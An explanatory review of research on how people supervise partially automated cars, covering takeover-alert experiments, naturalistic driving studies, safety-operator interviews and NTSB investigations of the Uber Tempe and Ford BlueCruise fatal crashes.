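An alarm can also indicate what the driver needs to do. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) had 45 people watch videos of driving and press keys to change lane or speed. Some cues specified which change they would have to make, and others signalled only that they would have to make one. People responded in 585 milliseconds on average after the specific cues and 628 milliseconds after the others. At motorway speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres in those 43 milliseconds.

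In half of the trials, another task interrupted people after the cue, as a ringing phone might. They had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word before they could respond to the driving task. An informative cue then saved them 37 milliseconds, compared with 50 without an interruption. Error rates were around 1% and did not differ reliably. It's hard to know how these results apply to driving a real car. Someone who looks up from a film on a busy motorway faces a much harder choice than one between two practised key presses. A specific instruction might save them far more time, but a wrong one could be dangerous.

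Designers can also give the warning in two stages, first a notice that a takeover is coming and later a command to act. Li and colleagues cite evidence that an early notice shortens braking reactions, but say it needs at least seven seconds to work. An early notice is therefore better suited to a motorway exit than to a sudden obstacle.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, tried the smell of peppermint as the early notice. Three seconds before the alarm, an experimenter received the signal to release it. Technical problems reduced the 54 planned trials to 33, with 18 people. Participants reported noticing the smell in only two of the eight early-release trials for which the researchers have an answer. The researchers do not claim that the smell worked. They point out that a signal is early only if the driver perceives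 it early, which is difficult to guarantee with a smell.

### What a simulator leaves out

Almost all of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used simulators, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. Volunteers may respond slowly because a crash can't hurt them, or unusually fast because people who come to a laboratory to try an automated car expect something to happen. The test track in Victor's study was more realistic, but those drivers also knew they were in an experiment.

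Habit is even harder to reproduce in an experiment. The drives that McWilliams and Ward reviewed lasted an hour at most, while the owner of a Level 2 car may use the system on the same commute for months. Experience could help, since Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster once they have been through a takeover. But an owner whose commute is trouble-free for months would get no practice at taking over, and might get used to looking at a phone.

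Researchers also cannot wait for a rare failure, so they have to stage one when the driver has had less than an hour to learn to trust the car.

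## Drivers and safety operators observed and interviewed on real roads

Habits take weeks to form, so some researchers fit cameras to ordinary cars and let people drive them as usual. In these naturalistic driving studies, drivers choose their own routes and decide when to switch on the automation, and the researchers don't stage emergencies. Afterwards, the researchers use the recordings to work out what the driver and the car did.

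### Cameras in an ordinary car

*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes one such set-up. One camera films the driver's face, another the driver's body and a third the road ahead. A recorder in the boot stores the video along with the car's position and the messages on its internal network, which show when the driver pressed a pedal or the automation switched off. All the recordings are timed by the same clock, so researchers can match a glance at a phone with the car's speed at that moment.

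By 2017, the project had recorded 122 drivers over 511,638 miles in 29 cars, most of them Teslas. Some people drove their own cars for over a year, and others borrowed one from MIT for a month. Earlier studies had mostly examined the seconds around crashes and near-crashes, which are easy to find because the car brakes suddenly. Fridman and colleagues also wanted to study the uneventful hours in between. They had 2.2 billion frames of drivers' faces, or about 20,000 hours of video, so they trained software to label where the drivers were looking.

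The borrowers were not a random sample of motorists. MIT checked their criminal and driving records and gave them about an hour and a half of training, and they knew cameras were filming them.

### What makes drivers take over

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected clips of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The clips come from openpilot, driver-assistance software that people can add to their own cars. In about two thirds of them, the carmaker's own system was driving and openpilot only recorded. Each clip runs from 10 seconds before the system switches off to 10 seconds after.

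In 60% of these takeovers, the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping for a traffic light or sign rather than responding to a failure. Wang and Zhou set these aside, along with unclear cases, and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or followed another vehicle. When team members labelled 325 clips a second time, they agreed with the original label in only 79% of cases.

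When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. The median gap was 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake often switches the system off, so this does not necessarily mean that drivers were stepping in early.

To find out what prompted the more dangerous takeovers, the researchers reviewed 749 that showed warning signs such as very hard braking or a small safety margin. In 43% of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. There was a sharp bend in 16%, a large or very close vehicle nearby in 14%, and a vehicle cutting in front in 11%. In 97 cases, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared in the data late or did not match it. Because the researchers chose takeovers that looked dangerous, these percentages do not apply to takeovers in general.

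Drivers also seem to step in when the car brakes later than they would. Wang and Zhou modelled how people brake after a takeover and used the model to estimate what a person would have done one second earlier, while the system was still driving. The faster the car was closing on the vehicle ahead compared with this estimate, the more likely a takeover was in the next quarter of a second. However, the comparison barely improved the prediction of takeovers, raising the score from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

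### The seconds after a takeover

The clips are too short to show whether drivers changed their habits, but they do show what happened immediately after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by the time to collision:

Time to collision = distance to the vehicle ahead / closing speed

In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

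This doesn't mean that the drivers reacted badly. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind a slower vehicle and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. The driver brakes, and the closing speed drops by 2 metres per second every second. After five seconds, the car is 5 metres behind the slower vehicle and no longer gaining on it. Yet the time to collision falls to about 2.2 seconds over the first 2.8 seconds of braking, because the distance shrinks by a larger proportion than the closing speed does.

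The danger often peaks after the system has switched off, so Wang and Zhou recommend that carmakers have the car keep assessing whether the driver is braking enough. The recordings cannot show what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

The clips also don't reveal the most worrying drivers. The video shows only the road, so a driver who looked up from a phone at the last moment can't be told apart from one who was watching all along. A driver who should have taken over but didn't may not appear, because the researchers only collected clips in which the system switched off.

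### Learning to satisfy the reminders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, worked with MIT to film 14 people inside a Tesla Model 3 as they drove it for a month (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). None of them had used partial automation before. At the time, Autopilot checked whether drivers were attentive by measuring the turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed an icon and a flashing blue light, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

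The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). In about half of these cases, the cameras showed that the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Around the time of each reminder, the cameras showed drivers looking away from the road, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more than before, so the fall in escalated warnings did not mean they had become more attentive. They had learned how long they could ignore the reminder and how little they had to do to stop it.

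IIHS says it is hard to tell how this affected safety, because lapses were shorter but more frequent. Mueller and colleagues also see some reason for optimism, because stricter rules could teach drivers better habits if drivers learn exactly what the car enforces. But with only 14 drivers, a few people can dominate the results, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

The results from Volvos are similar but harder to interpret. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) observed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The drivers were more likely to eat, groom themselves or handle a phone when using Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, than when driving by hand. In the first two groups, this behaviour became more common in the second half of the month. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist, and this changed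 little over the month.

Volvo had updated the software between the groups, which may explain the third group's behaviour. But the researchers had also recruited that group for high motorway mileage and emphasised the system's benefits in its training, while the other two groups had heard more about its limits. With ten people or fewer in each group, the study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

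Some of the most striking figures describe rare behaviour. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, Reagan says that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. But across the three groups in the later study, drivers had both hands off for less than 1% of their motorway time.

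*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments, recordings of everyday driving and a survey. In the first session, people new to Level 2 systems paid more attention to the road with automation than without it. After six to eight weeks, their attention with automation had dropped on the simpler highway. Yet their brain activity showed no sign that automation had reduced their workload or engagement.

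### Why MIT judged its drivers vigilant

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 study based on MIT's recordings, reached a much more favourable conclusion. The drivers used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. The researchers examined 18,928 times Autopilot switched off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations". In *MIT Study*, the Slashdot contributor Rei gives a breakdown with a slightly lower total of 8,682. By that breakdown, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of these situations and responded quickly in another 4.5%. None responded slowly or missed it, and the remaining 4.9% fell under "other".

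The researchers concluded that the drivers maintained "functional vigilance". The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* quotes their definition, which covers both noticing critical signals and judging when to drive and when to supervise. A driver who eats a sandwich on an empty motorway but takes over before a difficult junction can accurately be described as vigilant by this definition, even though the same driver would accurately count as distracted in the IIHS studies.

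The different definitions probably explain most of the disagreement. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, cite a study in which people looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% with automation. They could still respond well to every tricky situation if they looked away only when little was happening, but they would be in trouble if something happened without warning on an easy stretch.

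The MIT researchers looked for tricky situations only among occasions when Autopilot switched off, so they would not have counted a hazard that a driver missed while Autopilot stayed on. Their count of zero missed situations is therefore less impressive than it looks.

Drivers also had to step in often. Rei gives a total of 323,384 miles, so the cars covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. It switched off about every six miles, and a tricky situation came up about every 13. Stepping in that often gives drivers plenty of practice, and the researchers acknowledged that Autopilot's flaws might have kept people vigilant, so the result may not apply to a more reliable system.

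Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article in The Drive, mainly objects to the sample. MIT recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where enthusiasts and shareholders might want to make Autopilot look good. It also screened and trained the people who borrowed its cars. These criticisms are fair, but screening and training can't fully explain the result. The 14 Tesla drivers in the IIHS study came from the same MIT programme, had also received training, and still became more distracted.

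Study length is the least convincing explanation. MIT recorded some owners for over a year, so if familiarity alone made people inattentive, MIT's drivers should have been less attentive than those in a one-month study. Niedermeyer expects vigilance to decline over a still longer period, especially among people without special training. That is plausible, but the study cannot test it.

### What owners say about their cars

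Owners can know that their car needs supervision and still think it safe to eat lunch at the wheel, so a survey that asks them whether the car drives itself may not reveal the problem. According to Mueller and colleagues, drivers do more of the things they shouldn't when a Level 2 system is on, and believe these things are safer then than when driving by hand. Regular users also tend to find reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike being locked out of the system. This matches the camera recordings from the Teslas, in which drivers put up with more reminders and avoided the escalated warnings.

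Owners do not necessarily become more cautious after experiencing failures. In an early survey of Tesla owners, Dikmen found that failures were common, but owners felt comfortable dealing with them and trusted the system more as they used it. A driver who has corrected several small errors may reasonably feel ready for the next one, even if it is of a different kind.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also said that serious crashes almost always involve experienced users. In remarks quoted by The Drive, he blamed complacency rather than "a lack of understanding of what Autopilot can do". Tesla has an interest in this explanation because it shifts attention away from the system's name and advertising. If it is right, though, many of the drivers most at risk would give the correct answer in a survey.

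Owners also have to guess why the car behaves as it does. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) examines these guesses, or "folk theories", and proposes that companies show drivers how the system makes decisions and let them help improve it.

### A safety operator's working day

People who supervise automated cars for a living have more training than owners but often know little more about the software. For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety operators from eight Chinese companies between March and July 2022. All had worked with Level 3 or Level 4 cars on public roads. Many had been taxi, lorry or ride-hailing drivers, and on average they had driven professionally for 6.8 years.

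New operators trained for a few weeks to a few months, first on closed grounds and then in city traffic. One said that about half of their group had failed the exams. After training, they worked alone in the car or with engineers, and usually drove for no more than an hour before a break. Some also recorded data or helped maintain the equipment.

The operators learned most from surprises. One knew from training that the radar often missed low objects, but said they fully understood this only after a startling encounter with one. Another needed about a year to get to know the car well, and even then an update could change its behaviour, and the engineers could not always say how. A remote engineer told one operator that a fault was fixed, but the car almost hit an obstacle during the test.

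Other road users added to the operators' work. Some drivers stopped on purpose to see how the autonomous cars behind them would react. The cars also braked so cautiously that operators had to watch for vehicles coming up behind.

Of the 26 operators, 24 said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving by hand. Few said their attention declined over time, and some said it increased. This seems to contradict decades of research on vigilance, but Chu and colleagues suggest several explanations. The operators took regular breaks, and city streets gave them plenty to respond to. They may also have been reluctant to admit to lapses that could cost them their jobs.

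Operators who feel tense do not necessarily notice more hazards. One operator called the work "very brain-intensive" and felt very tired by the end of the day. Without camera recordings of these operators, nobody can tell whether they caught more hazards late in a shift or just worked harder to catch the same number.

### When operators decide to step in

Engineers study takeovers to find faults in the car, but an operator who steps in early may prevent them from learning what the car would have done. Some companies therefore asked operators to wait longer, although a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in each extra second. Others told operators to take over as soon as anything felt wrong.

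The operators said that in an emergency they ignored these instructions and acted on instinct. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car might be making the right decision. This protects them if the car has missed a hazard, but they may also interrupt a correct manoeuvre. In most of the cars, the automation switched off completely once they intervened.

The way companies assigned blame gave operators another reason to intervene. Eight said they could be punished or dismissed over an accident, and about two thirds considered their company's rules unfair. One said operators could be blamed either way, for helping to cause a crash if they took over just before it or for failing to do their job if they didn't. Most said they would intervene anyway, including one who told the researchers, "I'll take over even if I can't save it".

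Curiosity, as well as safety and blame, could affect an operator's decisions. One operator admitted to occasionally letting the car behave strangely on an empty road to see what it would do.

The outsourcing company TaskUs studied operators in the field and describes a broader job. Operators take manual control when necessary, but they also provide roadside support and help passengers. TaskUs proposes a programme to improve their wellbeing and performance. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, so its account is better evidence of what the job involves than of how well operators do it.

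### Trained operators and ordinary owners

Operators have several advantages over owners. Their employers select them, test them and limit their time at the wheel. Operators can be fired for a mistake, while an owner who stops paying attention usually gets a reminder on a screen. Test cars also need frequent corrections, which keeps operators in practice.

Training and instructions do not guarantee attention, as Google learned when one of its employees searched the back seat for a phone charger. Operators, unlike owners, may also face pressure to wait before stepping in. Both groups supervise cars whose software keeps changing. The Teslas in Mueller's study ran 12 software versions, and the dealer's paperwork for the Volvo updates barely explained the changes.

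No study described here compared operators and owners in the same car on the same roads. Operators said in interviews that their attention stayed steady or rose, whereas cameras recorded owners and volunteers becoming more distracted. The difference may be due to the people, the cars or the research method. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to film operators over several months and interview them about the same shifts.

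### Why everyday recordings rarely contain a disaster

If a Level 2 system made 10 dangerous errors per million miles, the 14 Tesla drivers would probably have encountered none in their 12,000 miles on Autopilot. MIT's researchers could expect about one in their 112,500 miles, with a 32% chance of none.

Errors that the driver also misses would be rarer still. If drivers missed one error in ten, researchers would need about ten million miles of automated driving to record ten missed errors. Wang and Zhou found many more dangerous moments by collecting takeovers from hundreds of drivers, but their clips do not show how many miles those drivers covered without a takeover.

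## Crash investigations where the person at the wheel did not intervene

Crash investigators start with a dangerous error that a driver missed and work backwards. Researchers who film everyday driving could wait years to record one. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates a small number of road crashes. It looks for causes but does not assign legal blame, and it can recommend changes but not order them. People suing for damages cannot use its reports as evidence.

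### What investigators can reconstruct

How much investigators learn depends largely on what the car recorded. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concerns an Uber test car that recorded almost everything, including sensor data, the software's decisions and video of the safety operator for the whole 39-minute trip.

Private cars store far less data. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes, each involving a Ford. The cars' airbag controllers stored speed, braking and steering for the last five seconds before the crash, and another unit stored five seconds of data on where the driver was looking. A third unit should have stored what the car's sensors detected in the last two seconds, but in one crash it recorded nothing. American law does not require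 carmakers to record whether partial automation was on, and neither the police nor the investigators could have established that it was without Ford's help.

Physical evidence fills some of the gaps. The filament of a lit bulb is hot, so it stretches in a violent impact. Investigators examined the tail lights of a car that one of the Fords hit and could tell that a brake light or parking light had been on.

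Interviews are less reliable than device records and camera footage. The Uber operator said she had been attending to the automated driving system's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. One of the Ford drivers told the company he was "definitely paying attention to the road", but the car's camera showed him looking mostly at the navigation screen. People may misremember the seconds before a crash.

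### Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. A Volvo XC90 was approaching in the far lane at about 72 km/h. Uber had fitted it with an experimental automated driving system, and a safety operator sat at the wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h and killed her. It was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car.

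The table follows the sequence that NTSB reconstructed from the car's data and video.

| Time before impact | What the software registered | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | A vehicle, outside the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 s | An unknown object, standing still | Looked down |
| 4.2 s | A vehicle, standing still | Looked down |
| 3.9 s | A vehicle driving along the next lane | Looked down |
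| 3.8 to 2.7 s | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | Looked down |
| 2.6 s | A bicycle, standing still | Looked down |
| 2.5 s | A bicycle riding along the next lane | Looked down |
| 1.5 s | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer round it | Looked down |
| 1.2 s | A bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer round; the software held back the brakes for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
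| 0.2 s | A collision still ahead; an alarm sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown | Watched the road |
| 0.02 s | Automation switched off by the operator's steering | Turned the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, at a distance of about 107 metres, but the software kept changing its label for her. With each change, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions it could not calculate her speed, so it treated her as stationary. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she would continue along the traffic lane she was in.

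Neither assumption allowed for somebody walking across the road. In four seconds, the pedestrian had moved from the turning lanes, across the next lane and into the edge of the car's lane. Her positions alone would have shown where she was going, however the software classified her. The software also didn't account for the possibility that people might cross away from a marked crossing, although Uber trained its operators for this and several said they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

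### The second in which the car held back

Uber's engineers worried that the car might brake hard for a hazard that did not exist and be hit from behind. They therefore programmed the software to take no action for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. The software did not alert the operator when this second began. The engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking force that built up faster than a set limit.

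If braking within the permitted limit could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The delay looks like the obvious culprit, but a rough calculation suggests that removing it alone would have achieved little. When the second began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at 19.3 metres per second. If it had braked at once at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, its speed at impact would have been:

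√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s, or 29 km/h

But the software also let deceleration increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and quadrupled the limit.

Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In some emergencies, Uber's own system left the braking to the person at the wheel. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

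### The operator and the missing colleague

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Many drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so even an attentive operator might not have braked soon enough to stop.

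The operator had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her performance a few months earlier. Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, so she had good reason to trust them.

When she began training, every test car carried two people, one at the wheel and one in the passenger seat who noted anything unusual on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, Uber put a simpler tablet in the cars and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car. Uber's spokesperson said the second person had been there for data, not safety, though some employees had warned managers that staying alert alone would be harder.

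A second person in the car could have been useful without spotting Herzberg, because it is much harder to watch television at the wheel with a colleague in the next seat. Uber was right, though, that somebody typing notes on a laptop is not watching the road all the time.

A camera also recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Because supervisors checked so few recordings, the number of other operators they missed is unknown. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of this operator before the crash.

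The gap in supervision was one of several safety gaps at Uber's self-driving division, which employed more than a thousand people but had no safety department, no manager whose only job was safety, and no formal safety plan. The division had a drug-testing policy but did not test the operator before hiring her or after the crash.

### Causes, charges and changes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced.

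In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors did charge the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, which fits the complaint that the nearest human gets the blame.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. It put a second person back in the car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and modified the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also fitted a camera that sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent the video to a supervisor.

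The NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety report from every company testing automated cars on public roads, and to assess whether each company had adequate safeguards, including checks on the operator's attention. These reports had been voluntary. The NTSB also urged Arizona to examine companies' plans for dealing with inattentive operators before letting the companies test.

### Two Fords and three stationary cars

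Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. They must still watch the road, and a camera checks that they do. Unlike Uber's operators after 2018, they have no supervisor who receives the video.

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 pm, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving itself along the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. It hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight, dry and lit, and a driver could have seen the Honda from nearly 400 metres away, about 12 seconds at that speed. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was probably almost four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

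Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E was travelling through a motorway work zone in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h), where the limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). Both other drivers died. One was standing outside, and the other was getting out of the Elantra.

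Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision in either crash. The cars did not react because Ford's adaptive cruise control, above 65 mph (105 km/h), does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Radar can have trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a sign or a bridge, and Ford did not want its cars to brake suddenly for bridges. The owner's manual warned that the system was not designed to avoid crashes, but it did not mention this limit.

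Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and it was on in both cars. It brakes only when the combined radar and camera data give a very high level of confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest level of confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to identify a stationary car at night and high speed. It also said that it weighed the risk of false alarms the same way the rest of the industry does.

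Ford's engineers faced the same problem as Uber's and also relied on the driver to solve it. When a Mach-E approached a stopped car at motorway speed at night, the driver was the only dependable safeguard.

### How the camera judges attention

A driver monitoring system uses images of the driver's face to decide whether to sound a warning. In the Mach-E, a small camera on the steering column films the driver's eyes and head. The software estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen, the instruments, a side window or the footwell. It treats the driver as attentive only when the gaze is in the windscreen zone.

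Five seconds after the driver looks away from the windscreen, the car displays a message and usually sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds after the message. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning they can feel. Finally, it brakes to 10 km/h or to a complete stop.

When the driver looks at the windscreen, the timer goes back to zero. A single glance of 0.2 seconds is enough.

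Suppose a driver looks at the central screen for 4.8 seconds, glances up for 0.2 seconds, and repeats this for ten minutes. They watch the road 4% of the time, and at 120 km/h the car covers 160 metres during each look away. The timer never reaches five seconds, so the car never warns them. A rule based on total time spent looking away, such as a warning after ten seconds within any twenty, would alert this driver after 10.4 seconds.

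The driver in San Antonio was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time and at the road for at most about a second in total. His last look at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

The system had warned the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second warning the Honda was about 270 metres ahead. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to respond and then braked firmly would have needed about 185 metres to stop. The warning therefore came early enough to avoid the crash, but only by chance, because the camera responds to the driver's gaze and not to the road. The chime is a prompt to look up, not a sign of a hazard ahead. A quick look is enough to meet the timer's requirement, and from a distance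 a stationary car is hard to distinguish from a moving one.

In the Philadelphia crash, the driver's gaze stayed in the windscreen zone for all of the last five seconds, and the camera system rated her attentive with high confidence. But a still from two seconds before the impact shows her holding what looks like a phone just above the steering wheel. The software calculates the direction of a driver's gaze but not how far away they are focusing, so it treats looking at a phone in front of the windscreen as looking at the road. To tell the difference, it would have to recognise the phone or the hand holding it.

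Drivers can learn to exploit both flaws. Mueller and colleagues filmed new Tesla owners, who learned within a month how little they had to do to satisfy a sensor in the steering wheel. The Philadelphia driver had received a warning 26 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB thinks she was probably holding her phone where it would not trigger another. That inference is plausible, but the investigators never interviewed her.

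### Distraction, drink, speed and design

The two crashes look alike from outside, but different things would have prevented them.

In San Antonio, distraction was the main factor. The police saw no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking, and he was less than 5 mph over the limit. A driver ahead of him had seen the same Honda and changed lanes. The NTSB attributes the Ford driver's distraction to relying too heavily on the automation. Drivers look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, so nobody can be sure he would have behaved differently without BlueCruise. But somebody who looks away for more than five seconds at 120 km/h in an ordinary car will probably start to drift out of the lane, and the drift may make them look back at the road, a reminder they don't get when the car is steering.

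In Philadelphia, the driver was probably impaired as well as distracted. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a state limit of 0.08, and a test also found cannabis. Alcohol can slow drivers' reactions and make them more willing to use a phone at the wheel, so nobody can say exactly how much alcohol and distraction each contributed to the crash. Ford designed the camera to detect only distraction, so it could not have detected alcohol impairment.

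Speed is easier to separate. A driver on that curve could see the Elantra from at least about 160 metres away, unless a car ahead blocked the view. With 160 metres of clear view and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the margin was:

| Speed | Distance needed to brake | Distance left for reacting | Time left for reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.4 mph (117 km/h) | 87 m | 73 m | 2.2 s |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 34 m | 126 m | 6.3 s |

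At the speed limit, even a driver who was slow to react would have had a fair chance of avoiding the crash. The car would also have been more likely to avoid it even if the driver had never looked up, because its cruise control responds to stationary vehicles at that speed and its emergency braking had done well in tests at lower speeds.

Ford's design made it easy to speed. BlueCruise works hands-free at up to 80 mph (129 km/h), and a lower limit in a work zone does not switch it off. An optional feature adjusts the car's speed to the limit, but drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph more. The car did not record whether this feature was on. If it was on and relied on the car's map, which still had the road's old limit of 55 mph, it could have allowed 75 mph, which is faster than the car was going. If the camera had read the 45 mph signs, the maximum would have been 65 mph.

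### What the board asked for

In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that Ford change the system that monitors drivers in its new cars so that it adds up short distractions over time, can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone, and warns drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to prevent BlueCruise from working when emergency braking is off, and to cap how far drivers can exceed the speed limit.

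Requiring emergency braking would not have changed either crash, because both drivers had left it on. The changes to the camera and the speed setting address what went wrong, but they apply to new vehicles and would not change the Mach-Es already on the road.

NTSB's recommendations to NHTSA apply to more than one company. NTSB asked for minimum standards for driver monitoring, a record of what partial automation was doing before a crash, and cars that notify the manufacturer automatically when they crash. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing these systems, including maximum speeds that match what the sensors can handle. It repeated an earlier request that all new cars have technology to detect a drunk driver and limit or prevent driving.

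NHTSA, the regulator, has a mixed record on such requests. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash involving partial automation, the NTSB asked for better crash data. NHTSA planned to work on a rule on this but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. Congress gave the Department of Transportation until November 2024 to require technology against drunk driving, but NHTSA was still analysing public comments on the idea in 2026.

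Under a rule NHTSA issued in 2024, most new cars must be able to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) from September 2029, including at night. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph (145 km/h), they must at least begin to brake. To estimate the rule's possible effect at 74 mph, NTSB calculated that a car that began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph (63 km/h). According to a study NTSB cites, that would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

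This rule could save more people in the Honda driver's position than a better camera would, because it works even when no one is watching the road. But it covers only one kind of hazard, and a Level 2 car will still depend on its driver to respond to a closed lane or an officer's raised hand.

### Crashes without a count of successes

All three investigations exist because a person failed to intervene, so they show in detail how that can happen but not how often.

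Crash investigations alone cannot show how often drivers fail to intervene, because usually nobody records the times a driver steers round an obstacle. Suppose drivers using a hands-free system come up behind a stationary car 1,000 times in a year and avoid it 998 times. They miss 0.2% of the hazards, and investigators have two crashes to examine. If drivers met a stationary car only ten times and avoided it eight times, they would miss 20% of the hazards, but investigators would still have two crashes, and the files might look identical.

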